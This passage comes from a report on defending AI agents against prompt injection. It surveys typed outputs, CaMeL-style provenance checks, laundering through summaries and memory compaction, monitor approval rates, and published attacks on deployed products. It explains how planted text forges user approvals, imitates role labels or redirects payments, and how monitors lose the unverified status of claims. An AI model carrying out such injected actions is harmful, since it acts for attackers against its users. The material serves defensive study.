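In Black Hat slides, Brauchler calls a similar approach datatype gating. It lets non-string objects, as well as the numbers and list selections mentioned earlier, pass from an untrusted model to a trusted one. In one example, a shopping assistant's quarantined model reads product reviews and recommends a raincoat. The trusted model receives only the coat's product number, and the user has to confirm the purchase.

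In another example, Brauchler describes a model that reads a product description and suggests how many units to buy. If it returns a paragraph, a malicious description can influence everything the trusted model does next. If it returns a whole number, the worst outcome is a wrong quantity, which the user can correct before paying.

Brauchler's rule allows only ordinary code to check the type, which prevents another attack. A model that has read an injection could return text labelled as a number, and a second model asked to verify the type could accept that label. The label has no effect on ordinary code that checks the value itself. The shop's code rejects any object whose category isn't on the list of eight.

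Brauchler also allows the list to include suggested actions for the trusted model to carry out. This makes sense if every action is harmless, but a choice from a fixed list of actions can serve as an instruction. Suppose the shop added a "next_step" field with the options "refund", "replace" and "escalate". The field would carry only about 1.6 bits, but a stranger who could influence it might be able to order a refund.

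Treating a checked value as trusted is an endorsement, so every option on the list has to be acceptable, including "refund".

### Tool Result Parsing

In *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026) also try to reduce what the main model reads, but they leave the format rules to a model. Their method, Tool Result Parsing, starts from the observation that tools usually return more than an agent needs. For example, an agent that needs only an email address may receive a whole contact record, including comments that someone else wrote.

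Before the agent calls a tool, a step called ParseData prompts the model to specify what data it expects, their format, and the limits on their values. For instance, an email address should look like one, and an age should be between 0 and 120. After the tool returns its result, the model extracts only the data that meet this description, and the agent continues with those.

The prompt contains the rules, and the model that applies them has just read the untrusted result. Yu and colleagues describe no separate check in ordinary code. The permitted types also include strings. If the user wants a summary of an email, the agent needs the email's text, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that ParseData may then pass on an injection.

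Long text goes through a second step, CheckTool, which shows the text to the model and checks whether the model tries to call a tool. If it does, the model rewrites the text without the words that caused the call; otherwise the text passes unchanged. CheckTool is therefore a detector followed by a sanitiser, with no rule about format. It can miss a false statement that would later lead the agent to choose the wrong payee, because such a statement may not trigger a tool call during the check.

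Yu and colleagues tested both steps on AgentDojo with three open models. The table gives results with no defence, with ParseData alone, and with ParseData followed by CheckTool. The attack figures are for the most successful of three standard attacks.

| Model | Attack success | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 26.5% → 4.5% → 0.5% | 61.9% → 54.6% → 48.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.2% → 1.7% → 0.0% | 49.5% → 38.1% → 28.9% |
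| Qwen3 32B | 29.8% → 2.0% → 0.1% | 83.5% → 63.9% → 45.4% |

The combination stopped nearly all the attacks, but Qwen3 then completed only slightly more than half as many tasks as before. Yu and colleagues found that models with stronger reasoning did better at ParseData but made more mistakes with CheckTool, because they deleted harmless information that they mistook for a trigger. With a simpler defence, which selects the agent's tools before the agent reads any results, Qwen3 completed 72.2% of tasks, but 7.9% of attacks succeeded.

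All three attacks use fixed templates that were not adapted to the defence. The zero for Llama is an experimental result that the design does not ensure, because nothing in Tool Result Parsing prevents a string from reaching the main model. Jacob and colleagues, by contrast, expected zeros from their design.

Yu and colleagues also exclude attacks that change a value without causing an unauthorised tool call. In their example, a user asks an agent to pay a doctor, and the agent finds a planted record that lists an attacker's email address as the doctor's. The address has the right format and the user did ask for a payment, so neither step necessarily blocks the payment.

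### Harmful values that fit the schema

A value can fit its type and still be the one the attacker wanted. The recruitment company Indeed has tested this with a system that rates how well a résumé meets each of an employer's criteria. For each criterion, the model must return a whole number from 0 (no evidence in the résumé) to 4. Each rating can carry only about 2.3 bits, and the AI company's interface guarantees that the output fits the schema.

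Akdemir and Levy, in *Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI*, added injections to résumés and compared their ratings with those of the originals. They ran 1,200 experiments, one for each combination of ten injections, five OpenAI models, twelve prompt arrangements and two response formats. Each experiment covered 50 job-candidate pairs, with 485 criteria in total. They counted an injection as successful if it caused a statistically significant fall in the share of zero ratings.

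By that measure, injections succeeded in 52.1% of experiments with GPT-4.1 mini, 9.6% with the full GPT-4.1 and 0.8% with o4-mini, a model that reasons before answering. Because these are shares of experiments, not of candidates, an attack with a small effect on each résumé could count as a success, and one that worked only occasionally could count as a failure. But the schema didn't prevent the attacks, since an undeserved 4 is still valid output.

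Changing the prompt helped far more than the schema did. In the most effective setup, the developer marked the résumé as untrusted and told the model that the candidate was trying to manipulate it. Injections then succeeded in two of 50 experiments, both with the smallest model. Akdemir and Levy haven't yet measured how such warnings affect the overall quality of the ratings, so honest candidates might be rated less accurately.

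Some tests also included a true-or-false field in which the model had to state whether the résumé contained an injection. In one arrangement, this reduced successful injections from 27 to 17 out of 50, but in another they rose from 25 to 27. An extra field can evidently affect how the model fills in the others, but not reliably.

A smaller example shows how precisely an attacker can sometimes choose a value. *I Found a Prompt Injection in My Own IDS Triage Tool*, a post by aaronphifer1 shared on the forum Hacker News, describes a program that reads alerts from a home network's intrusion detection system. A small language model classifies each alert as real, a false positive or uncertain, and gives its confidence as a number from 0 to 1. Ordinary code rejects any answer that doesn't fit this schema.

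The developer tried three attacks through parts of an alert that an outsider controls, and one succeeded. The model returned exactly the verdict and confidence that the attacker had specified, and the code accepted both. Marking the outside text as untrusted and telling the model to ignore instructions in it didn't stop the attack. This was an informal test of one small model, so it doesn't show how often such attacks work. But it shows that a confidence score is a poor safeguard when the same model produces it, because a rule that automatically dismisses alerts only at 0.95 confidence or above would not have stopped this attack.

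Even one bit can matter. A similar tool by Wolf Solutions has a true-or-false field indicating whether to alert a human. An attacker who can change that field to false may not need to influence anything else.

Nikolić and colleagues studied the problem more systematically by asking a model to play an attacker who could make the quarantined model return any permitted value. Most of the attacks it found would only make the agent fail or waste time, but two affected security. In one, a user asks the agent to invite a colleague to a particular project. The project names are hidden from the agent, so it asks the quarantined model whether each project is the right one and stops at the first "true". If the attacker makes the model return "true" for the attacker's own project, the agent sends the invitation from that project. In the other, the agent gives the wrong person access to the user's project.

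Nikolić and colleagues suggest asking about all the candidates at once and treating more than one "true" as a sign of tampering. They also send each piece of untrusted text to the quarantined model in a separate call, so that an injection in one review can't affect how the model rates the others. The shop should do the same with its emails, because if one call processed 20 complaints and returned 20 JSON objects, a single malicious email might change the order numbers in all of them.

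Types therefore limit an attacker to a known set of outcomes. The shop can tolerate a message about a damaged kettle being filed under late deliveries, but not a refund on an order that a stranger picked, even though the order number carries only 16.6 bits. A range check won't prevent that refund, because every existing order number passes it. The shop could instead require a login and use ordinary code to confirm that the order belongs to the account.

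### Passing strings by reference

The shop may still want the summary, for instance so that an employee can read it. FIDES, the Microsoft system described earlier, would store it in a variable and show the main model only the variable's name. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, recalls proposing this technique in April 2023 as part of the dual-LLM pattern. The shop's main model might then receive:

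```json
{
  "category": "damaged_item",
  "order_number": 48213,
  "summary": "$summary_1"
}
```

The main model, which has the tools, can output a command to display `$summary_1` on an employee's screen, and ordinary code then inserts the text. Programmers call this passing a value by reference. The summary still contains 1,300 bits, but none of them reaches the main model.

This protection lasts only as long as the text stays out of the main model's prompt. The scheduling agent built by Jacob and colleagues passes the other person's meeting description by reference and writes it into the user's calendar, which the main model can also read. If the main model reads descriptions when it arranges the next meeting, that text will reach it unless ordinary code hides the field or the calendar records that the text came from outside.

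Passing by reference also prevents the main model from reasoning about the content. The shop's main model can't decide that an unusual complaint deserves a replacement instead of a refund if it never reads the complaint. References therefore suit text that only needs to reach a person or a file, and typed fields are better for the few facts a decision depends on.

### CaMeL and the wrong recipient

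References protect the plan but not the values that it uses. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who developed CaMeL, illustrated this with a user who asks an assistant to send Bob a document that he requested at a meeting. The meeting notes contain both the name of the document and Bob's email address. With the dual-LLM pattern, the assistant would proceed as follows:

1. The privileged model writes a plan based only on the user's request.
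2. A tool fetches the meeting notes.
3. The quarantined model extracts the document's name and Bob's address, and stores each under a name.
4. A tool fetches the document.
5. Another tool sends it to the stored address.

If an attacker can write in the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The privileged model never reads the injection, and every step runs in the planned order, but the document goes to the attacker. A schema won't prevent this. In a similar example from Willison, the plan requires the quarantined model to return a valid email address, and the attacker's address is valid.

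CaMeL's solution is to record where each value came from. The privileged model writes its plan in a restricted version of Python, and a special interpreter runs it. The interpreter attaches two records to every value, one listing its sources and the other listing who may read it (*CaMeLoT*, 2026). Before each tool call, a policy checks the tool, the arguments and their records, then allows or denies the call.

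In the example, the address came from the notes, so a policy can refuse to send anything to it unless it is already on a trusted list or the user approves it. If the second record lists only the user and Bob as permitted readers of the document, the policy can also refuse to send it to anyone else. Neither check depends on recognising an injection or on whether the address looks suspicious.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the injections in AgentDojo while completing a comparable number of tasks. But someone has to write and maintain its policies, and Willison, like Microsoft, worries about asking users for approval often. Like SPILLWAY's destination check, the policies also do little about false or malicious text sent to the right person.

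### Field types compared

The table assumes that ordinary code has already checked the type of each value.

| Field | Can it carry an instruction? | Can it carry a harmful value? | What check helps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True or false | No | Yes, such as an answer that suppresses an alert | Confirm the fact from another source before acting |
| Choice from a fixed list | Only one that the developer put on the list | Yes, such as an undeserved top rating | Make sure that every option would be acceptable |
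| Number within a range | No | Yes, such as an excessive quantity | Set a low maximum and ask the user to confirm |
| Number without a range, or a long list | In theory, as an encoded message | Yes | Limit the range and the length |
| Order or product number | No | Yes, such as someone else's order | Look up the record and check who owns it |
| Email address or other short string | Possibly | Yes, such as an attacker's address | Allow only known values, or ask the user |
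| Free text that the main model reads | Yes | Yes | No format check is enough, so limit the model's tools |
| Free text passed by reference | Not to the main model | Yes, to whoever reads it later | Check its origin and destination at each tool call |
| Field names that a model makes up | Yes | Yes | Fix the names in the schema |

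## Experiments on summaries and stored memory

Text can affect a system long after a model first reads it. Assistants keep notes about their users, and coding agents summarize their own conversations that grow too long for the model to read at once. Later steps use the note or summary. If the shop kept a model-written note on each customer, a stranger's email from March could influence a refund in June, even if the shop had deleted the email by then.

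Three things can go wrong when a model condenses untrusted text. An outsider's instruction may survive in the summary. The summary may contain no instruction but still change what a later model does, through the facts, tone or emphasis it carries over. Or the system may lose the record of who wrote the original or whether anyone checked it. Researchers call all three "laundering". Most tests of sanitisers can't distinguish between these problems because they count only the attacks that the main model carries out.

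### Hostile messages and summaries rated clean

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, studied how text can influence agents without giving them an instruction. They simulated discussion threads in which AI agents replied to political Reddit posts, and ran each thread twice. A prompt told the first agent to be hostile in one run and constructive in the other, neutral run. The post, the order of replies, the random seed and the other agents' ordinary prompts stayed the same. Political posts can provoke heated replies by themselves, so comparing the two runs shows how much of the later hostility the first agent caused.

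After each reply, GPT-4o-mini updated a summary of under 80 words covering the discussion's key points and tone. A public classifier called Detoxify scored the summaries and replies from 0 to 1, and Wang and colleagues counted scores above 0.5 as toxic. In 200 pairs of threads, every summary scored below 0.5. They then calculated

gap = average toxicity of later replies in hostile runs − average toxicity of later replies in neutral runs

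using only replies that followed a summary rated clean. The averages were 0.141 and 0.001, a gap of 0.140.

The summary may not have caused all of this, because each agent also saw the message it was answering, and one was answering the hostile message itself. When agents saw only the summary, the gap was 0.097, but a second measure, the average difference across all later replies in each pair, was only 0.012. The two measures should be close when every summary passes the classifier, and Wang and colleagues don't explain why they differ so much. With Llama 3.1 8B in place of GPT-4o-mini, the gap was 0.015 even though agents could see earlier messages. The summaries probably had some effect, but its size is uncertain.

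Wang and colleagues also report that at least 99% of summaries scored below 0.03. This is incompatible with their average of 0.085 for summaries of hostile threads, since none reached 0.5. A stricter threshold might therefore have caught more summaries than they suggest.

They advise cleaning text before summarizing it. Redacting or rewriting hostile messages before summarization cut the gap to less than 0.001, while rewriting toxic summaries afterwards left it at 0.086. However, the second method rewrote only summaries that scored above 0.5, and none of the summaries produced without any cleaning scored that high. The result shows that a filter can't fix what its detector misses, so it doesn't establish that cleaning a finished summary is always too late.

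Nobody in these threads tried to make an agent do anything, so the experiment supports the case about injected instructions only by analogy. Hostility may spread between models more or less easily than a request to send money. Some of the influence may also have come from accurate reporting. Wang and colleagues describe one kind of summary that only notes that the discussion has become heated, which a person joining the thread would want to know. Similarly, the main model might refund more readily if the shop's sanitiser accurately reports that a customer is furious.

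### Coding agents that lose track of who spoke

*Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026) examined the loss of the record of where each message came from. When a coding agent's conversation approaches the limit of what its model can read, the agent's software has a model summarize the earlier part and continues from the summary, a process called compaction. Before compaction, the software records whether each message came from the user, the model or a tool.

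Some agents store who wrote each message as typed data, in a field that the message's text can't alter. Others flatten the conversation into one long string, where only a written label before each message shows who wrote it. Outside content can imitate these labels, and the software does nothing to prevent it, so text from a web page can look exactly like something the user wrote.

Dabirsiaghi tested nine open-source coding agents with models from three companies, using each agent's summarizing prompt and way of passing on the conversation. Every agent received the same planted text, which falsely claimed that the user had already approved a command. The table shows how many summaries recorded the approval as the user's own.

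| How the software passes on roles | Agent | False approval attributed to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Written labels | pi, opencode, Aider | 15 of 15 each |
| Written labels | OpenHands | 14 of 15 |
| Written labels | Cline | 13 of 15 |
| Typed data | Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Continue | 0 of 15 each |

In a comparison group without the planted text, no summary contained the approval. The four typed agents together had no failures in 60 runs, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 5%. Their summaries often included the planted command but attributed it to a document.

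Dabirsiaghi blames the software because it destroys the information about who wrote each line before the model sees the text. Even a perfect model couldn't tell two possible authors apart if their text looked identical. Other results support this. In a separate test of pi with a wider set of planted texts, the success rate was between 67% and 69% for all three companies' models. The same words succeeded 87% of the time with an imitation label and 6% without one.

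Gemini CLI's prompt warns the model about injections, but when Dabirsiaghi tested it with flattened conversations, which the real product doesn't use, it still failed in 46% to 62% of cases. It never failed with typed messages.

The outcome still depends partly on the model. Claude Opus 5 refused to summarize 10 of 18 conversations containing an overtly malicious version of the attack. Keeping typed roles makes it possible for a model to attribute text correctly but doesn't guarantee that it will. Ye and colleagues found that models often go by how text sounds instead of by its role.

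### Acting on a false memory

A false approval in a summary does harm only if a later agent relies on it. Dabirsiaghi gave a new agent summaries containing the false approval, a genuine approval from the user, or no approval. After a short conversation, the agent ran the command in five of five runs with the false approval, five of five with the genuine one, and none of five with neither. After a conversation about ten times as long, the counts were two, two and none. The agent ran the command less often after the longer conversation, but was no better at telling the false approval from the genuine one. With five runs in each group, the test could have missed a moderate difference.

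A false restriction was similarly effective. When the summary said a file was off limits, agents planned to avoid it 98% of the time if the restriction came from the user and 92% of the time if it came from the planted text. Without any restriction, they planned to avoid it 6% of the time.

Most of these tests connected real components in an artificial setting. Dabirsiaghi also ran the complete pi program with a scripted user. The agent executed the command after compaction in three of six sessions with the planted text and none of five without it. In the three successful attacks, the agent had examined the material and refused the command before compaction. The summary sometimes kept the agent's refusal, which protected the user, and sometimes dropped it. In CausalArmor, by contrast, the problem was that the agent's earlier reasoning preserved the attacker's claim.

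In one session, the record of the command's origin was gone, and the agent described the command as previously approved. The attack still failed because the agent refused to run it.

Developers of the affected agents could neutralise imitation labels before joining messages. Dabirsiaghi expects this to cut the attack's success rate to roughly the 6% seen without labels. Another defence uses ordinary code to compare claims attributed to the user with the user's actual messages. It caught 77% of the false attributions and wrongly downgraded 2% of legitimate claims, but nobody has tested it against attackers who adapt to it.

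### The role of the summary itself

Codex kept its typed roles in Dabirsiaghi's test, but they can still disappear one step later, when the software inserts the finished summary into the conversation. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex. Every time, the software inserted the summary as a user message, which gives everything in it the user's role, including quotations from documents.

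Progent is a defence that uses the user's latest request to decide which tool calls to allow. Fei and colleagues tested it on banking tasks with planted injections, and had it write a new policy for each request. When they supplied a summary as a user message, the policy named the attacker's account in 16 of 30 cases. When they changed only the role, supplying the identical text as a tool result, the policy named the account in none of 28 cases.

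They also removed the injected passage from 16 summaries and put them back in the user's position. Progent still granted new permissions in nine cases, but none named the attacker. With the unedited summaries, it had granted permissions naming the attacker in six cases. Progent could create permissions from a summary because it was in the user's position, and the injected passage directed some of those permissions to the attacker. The summarizer was GPT-4o-mini, instructed to preserve account numbers exactly, so injected details were more likely to survive than they would be in many products.

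Newer models are good at flagging instructions. Among 220 summaries by GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 that kept the attacker's details, 219 marked them as suspicious. They did much worse with plain data. In one test, a user gave an agent the landlord's account number, and the agent then read a notice with a different one. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. Progent's policy allowed payment to the account in the notice in 290 of 320 cases, and in none when Progent read only the user's words. In a follow-up with 80 runs, an agent working from the summary made the wrong payment 33 times.

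Fei and colleagues prove that better summarizing can't fully solve this. For any system that decides from text alone,

share of genuine records accepted − share of forged records accepted ≤ TV

where TV is again the total variation distance, here between texts containing genuine records and texts containing forged ones. If the distance is 0.1 and the system accepts 95% of genuine records, it must accept at least 85% of forgeries. A forged instruction often looks unusual, but a forged account number can look just like a real one. The system then needs information from outside the text, such as a reliable record of who wrote it.

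Their own defence lets the agent read the summary but gives Progent only the user's original messages, which ordinary code authenticates and copies unchanged. No attack succeeded in 40 test sessions when the agent worked from the summary. In October 2026 OpenAI made a related change to Codex, whose security reviewer now attributes summaries to the assistant. Fei and colleagues tested the reviewer with summaries rewritten to include a request the user never made. The reviewer approved five of 33 harmful calls before the change and none afterwards.

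### Claims that lose their unverified status

Records can also disappear without an attacker. Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, studied systems in which one agent proposes an action, others summarize and store the proposal, and a monitor decides whether to allow it. If the first agent says that an action is authorized but nobody has checked, the monitor needs to know both that the agent said so and that the claim is unchecked.

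Hu wrote 40 actions that would be acceptable only with proper authorization, including a $480 refund to a customer described in a support ticket. Monitors saw each action with four different notes. The table gives average approval rates for four of the eleven models tested.

| Note accompanying the action | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No claim of authorization | 24.3% | 75.1% | 39.5% | 77.0% |
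| Authorized according to another agent, unverified | 5.2% | 8.9% | 6.0% | 48.0% |
| Authorized | 60.1% | 97.5% | 98.5% | 99.5% |
| Authorized and verified | 60.9% | 97.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

These monitors treated a claim with no stated status almost exactly like a verified one. Others, such as Mistral 7B, approved nearly everything that came with a claim of authorization, even an unverified one, so losing the warning had little effect on their decisions.

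The third note omits both the source of the claim and the word "unverified", so the main comparison measures the combined effect of losing both. In another test, Hu kept only a label saying that the claim came from the requester. Qwen2.5 14B approved 87% of the actions with this label and 16% with the word "unverified". Llama approved 19% and 5%, respectively. Naming the source of a claim therefore doesn't always substitute for saying that it is unverified.

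Hu next measured how often ordinary processing removes the warning. Two advanced models judged whether 60 summaries and 250 stored notes still made the unverified status clear. Summarizers lost it completely in 10% to 13% of cases, nearly all with the smallest model. Memory compressors, which shorten text for storage, lost it in 36% to 90% of cases, depending on the model. All the summarizers and compressors had 14 billion parameters or fewer, so these rates may not apply to current commercial products.

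In a complete chain of summarizer, memory and monitor, the monitors approved 0% to 5% of the risky actions when the warning was intact and 57% to 81% when it was not. They also rejected 47% to 100% of 16 routine, safe actions when the warning was present, and stopped rejecting them when it was absent. The warning made the monitors more cautious about all requests but did not help them distinguish safe ones from risky ones.

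A better summarizer raised the share of notes that kept some wording about verification from 59% to 98%, but the monitors still approved 43% to 48% of risky actions. These summaries often stated the authorization first and put the caveat in a separate sentence at the end. Evidently, a caveat can remain in the text and still do little good if it is separated from the claim it qualifies.

Whether putting the status in a JSON field helped preserve it depended on the model. After one summarizing step, Llama 3.1 8B preserved the status in all 40 cases when it was in prose, but in only 10% when it was in a JSON field. Qwen2.5 7B preserved it in 20% to 25% of cases in prose and 85% to 88% in JSON. A model can lose a field when rewriting it, just as it can lose a sentence. If the shop's object had a field for who wrote the email, ordinary code, rather than a model, would have to copy it at every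 step.

### Measuring the three losses together

A system can lose nearly every record of where content came from and still block most attacks. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*. When a small model, Qwen2.5 3B, condensed outside content from AgentDojo tasks into stored memories, 99.0% of the memories presented that content as the user's own history or an established procedure, but only 8.3% of the attacks led to an unauthorised action.

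Filtering the finished memories by origin left attack success at 8.3%, because the memories no longer contained the information the filter needed. Xu and colleagues stopped all the attacks by having the platform record each source separately and having ordinary code check that record before risky actions. This defense depends on accurate records. In another test, when they forged 10% of the user confirmations, 8.8% of attacks succeeded.

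An experiment on the shop could separate all three losses. It would use three versions of one complaint: an honest email, the same email with an injection, and a version with slanted wording but no instruction. One model would summarize each version many times. The main model would then read every summary twice, once labeled as coming from a stranger and once as coming from staff.

The researchers would measure how often the instruction survives by calculating the share of summaries of the second email that still contain it, whether or not the main model obeys it. Comparing refunds after the slanted and honest emails, under the same label, would show how much a slanted email influences the model without an instruction. Comparing refunds for identical summaries under the two labels would show how much the record of origin matters. The researchers would also have to inspect the stored data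 to check whether the shop's software keeps that record, because they can't reliably tell from the main model's behaviour.

Fei and colleagues came closest to this design when they tested identical summaries in two roles and removed the injected passages from some of them. They didn't compare the edited summaries with new summaries of injection-free copies of the same documents, so their test can't show whether the injection also changed the rest of the summary.

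## Security assessments and field studies of deployed systems

Security testers, academic researchers and companies that run AI agents have published some evidence, much of it incomplete, on how heavily developers rely on screening in real products and how often injections turn up outside a laboratory. Experiments on screening models don't show either, because researchers choose the conditions.

### Findings from professional testers

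Brauchler writes that NCC Group's team has compromised dozens of AI applications. The Black Hat slides give three examples without naming the clients. The testers ran their own code inside one client's internal cloud environment, extracted administrator passwords through an application that looks up documents for a model, and took control of administrators' sessions. Brauchler presents these results as proof that the industry relies on guardrails as its main defence. However, the slides don't identify the guardrails or explain how the attacks got past them.

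NCC Group says many applications give a single model access to every function at all times, so an injection that the guardrail misses can reach any of those functions. It compares guardrails to web application firewalls, which block suspicious requests to a website. These firewalls stop some attacks, but the website still needs secure code.

NVIDIA's red team, which attacks AI systems to find weaknesses before release, also reports in *Practical LLM Security Advice from the NVIDIA AI Red Team* that one of its most serious recurring findings is software that runs code written by a language model. Lynch and Harang demonstrated this with PandasAI, which answers questions about data by having a model write Python code. A malicious question could evade the guardrail and make the host computer run the attacker's code. The attack combined untrusted input, a manipulable parser and a tool, a pattern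 they describe as recurring. The flaw has a public vulnerability number, so other people can check it.

Lynch and Harang add that most AI vulnerabilities do real damage only when combined with an ordinary software flaw. In PandasAI, that flaw was running generated code without isolating it from the host. A better guardrail would have made the attack harder, but isolation would have limited the damage from any attack that got through.

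These accounts can't show how often screening fails. NCC Group refers to "dozens" of applications and NVIDIA to "numerous and diverse" systems, but neither gives a count. Readers would also need to know how many of those systems had a guardrail or sanitiser, how many injections got past it, and how many it stopped. Companies that pay for testing also may not be typical.

NCC Group publishes few details because of client confidentiality, so outsiders can't check most of its cases. The company also sells such testing, which gives it a financial interest in the conclusion. Brauchler writes in the talk's abstract that the team's recommended designs "completely mitigate" injection attacks, but again gives no figures. NVIDIA publishes a guardrail toolkit and has no obvious reason to understate how well guardrails work. That it agrees with NCC Group makes the general pattern more credible, but how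 often the pattern occurs is still unknown.

### Eleven published attacks on agents

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, several universities and other organisations, examines eleven publicly documented attacks. Security researchers demonstrated them on real products, including ChatGPT, Microsoft 365 Copilot and the coding agents Devin and Cursor.

Only one of the eleven descriptions mentions an input filter. It covers an attack on DeepSeek's chatbot in which the attacker disguised the content to get past filtering. None describes a separate screening model. In one of the attacks on ChatGPT, however, untrusted text passed through a model before it took lasting effect. ChatGPT read a malicious document or web page and saved instructions from it in its memory of the user. Those instructions then made it send the user's later conversations to the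 attacker.

Some products had other safeguards. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data out, but its developers had mistakenly exempted one of them. The attack on Cursor worked only if the developer using it had switched off approval.

The eleven cases therefore provide little evidence of how often screening models fail. They are more useful for showing which controls were missing after a model read hostile text. The table groups the remedies that the paper proposes or implies.

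| Remedy | Attacks |
|---|---|
| Restrict the files, commands, ports or servers that the agent can use | Claude Code, Cursor, two attacks on Devin |
| Separate outside content from system tools or executable code | DeepSeek, agents that operate a computer |
| Prevent outside content from changing the agent's settings or memory | ChatGPT's memory, the coding agent Amp |
| Clean the model's output before other software uses it | Microsoft 365 Copilot, command-line tools |
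| Isolate the agent or track information flow | ChatGPT Operator, a browser agent |

None of these remedies depends on recognising an injection in the input. Cleaning output is also filtering, but it can be much easier than detecting injections, which can be worded in too many ways to list. For example, ordinary code can remove a known set of control codes before text reaches a terminal.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* marks secure information flow as violated in all eleven attacks, meaning that data or instructions moved somewhere the system should not have allowed. In six of them, it also marks the agent as having more privileges than it needed. These counts are approximate because the paper's summary table and attack descriptions disagree in places.

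The paper doesn't repeat the attacks with its remedies in place, so their effectiveness is judged rather than measured. It acknowledges that developers have no reliable way yet to work out the least access an agent needs for each new task. Ten of the eleven attacks come from the blog of one researcher, Johann Rehberger, and the blog is among the authors' affiliations. The attacks illustrate an argument and are not a representative sample.

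In EchoLeak, disclosed in 2025, an email could get past Microsoft's injection classifier and make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak internal data. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) reports that a researcher showed in August 2026 that a web page could make xAI's Grok leak a user's chats despite its guardrails.

### Injections on public web pages

Demonstrations by researchers don't show whether anyone else is planting injections. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. They then used software and manual review to exclude articles and tutorials that only quoted such phrases.

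A search of 1.2 billion archived web pages for known injection phrases found 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. The injections came from only 285 of 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). The true number must be higher, because searching for known phrases misses disguised injections and many in languages other than English. A website can also show an injection to AI agents but not to the archive's crawler.

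Site operators had placed about 81% of these injections on their own sites. Khodayari and colleagues then added results from two services that scan internet-connected computers, which brought the total to 15,387 injections, and classified them by purpose. Some had more than one. The most common purpose, found in 8,469 injections, was to make an AI system produce useless output. There were 4,093 meant to protect personal information or copyrighted material from reuse, and 3,096 meant to expose automated visitors. Only 13 were meant to extract secrets or a system's hidden instructions.

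Some less common purposes would matter to the shop in the support-email example. The researchers found 502 injections meant to produce positive reviews and 157 meant to make a system run commands. They also cite a Google report that malicious injections in Common Crawl rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The average for the public web is still a poor guide to the risk in an inbox, because an attacker can email the shop directly.

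Injections were often placed in JSON. Khodayari and colleagues found 1,716 in JSON objects, mostly in JSON-LD, a format that websites use to describe their pages to search engines. Visitors don't see this data, but software that collects web pages may pass it to a model. The finding confirms that people outside the laboratory already put instructions in the text fields of JSON. It doesn't show how well sanitisers work, because no sanitiser had produced these objects.

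The researchers also tested how a page's format affects a model. They chose 100 pages, each containing a different injection, and asked 13 models to summarize every page in four formats. Plain text contains only the words extracted from the page, while HTML also includes its markup. A snapshot describes the page's structure as a browser displays it. The raw response is everything the web server sent, including technical headers.

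| Format | Model followed the injection | Model produced no usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Raw response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Website owners hide most injections from human visitors, for instance by making the text tiny or matching its colour to the background. Khodayari and colleagues think that models use the markup to recognise hidden text as suspicious. Converting the page to plain text removes those clues, so the injection looks like any other sentence. The conversion may seem harmless, but it launders the injection without any model rewriting it.

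HTML and raw responses were often too long for the models, so some attacks failed only because the model couldn't process the input. That can't explain much of the gap between plain text and snapshots, since snapshots rarely caused such failures. The formats also may not all have contained the same injections. For example, an injection in a server's technical headers appears only in the raw response.

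Small models were the most vulnerable, following 8.0% of injections in plain text, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for the other groups. A developer who uses a small, cheap model to convert pages for a stronger one may therefore expose the weakest model to the most hostile text. In six runs, a model warned about the injection but still followed it.

All these rates come from summarizing pages without using tools or a screening model. They show that preprocessing can remove useful evidence, but they don't measure how often a complete web agent would do something harmful.

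### ConductorOne's summaries for privileged agents

ConductorOne provides software that manages who can use a company's computer systems. Its AI agents can approve or deny access requests, which may include a reason typed by the requester. ConductorOne's *Splitting AI Agents to Contain Prompt Injection* explains how the company handles this text.

In ConductorOne's system, privileged agents make the decisions but never read untrusted text directly. Ordinary code or a quarantined agent reads it first and usually converts it to a choice from a fixed list. If the decision requires more detail, the privileged agent receives a reworded summary. ConductorOne adopted this design because one mistaken approval could expose a customer's entire computing environment. It uses many specialised quarantined agents because it handles several kinds of untrusted text, including data from other companies' software.

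The quarantined agents have no approval tool and no information about the platform's database or programming interfaces. Each privileged agent has a fixed set of tools, such as approving, denying or reassigning a task, and cannot discover others. It also has its own account, with permissions that administrators can review and revoke. ConductorOne logs every action and passes tasks to a person when an agent can't complete them.

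These limits reduce what any one agent can do, but a fully compromised quarantined agent that can't approve a request can still write a misleading summary for an agent that can. ConductorOne therefore goes too far when it says that the quarantined agent "has nowhere to go". NCC Group's rule keeps such summaries away from any model that can take sensitive actions.

A summary can be misleading even if the quarantined agent works perfectly. ConductorOne gives the example of a user who calls a request critical and asks for immediate approval. The system discards the demand but still records that someone considers the request urgent. Anyone can therefore make a request look urgent by saying so, and a fixed list with an "urgent" option wouldn't prevent that.

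Customers can add restrictions, such as never letting contractors use production systems. ConductorOne describes these as additions to the agent's prompt. If ordinary code enforced the same restriction using the contractor's employment record, the agent could not break it, regardless of what a summary contained.

ConductorOne's design is a reasonable compromise when a decision needs some information from untrusted text and only a few actions are possible. However, the company reports no attack tests, so its account shows that developers use the design in a sensitive product but doesn't establish whether it resists injections.

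### Anthropic's classifiers and their error rates

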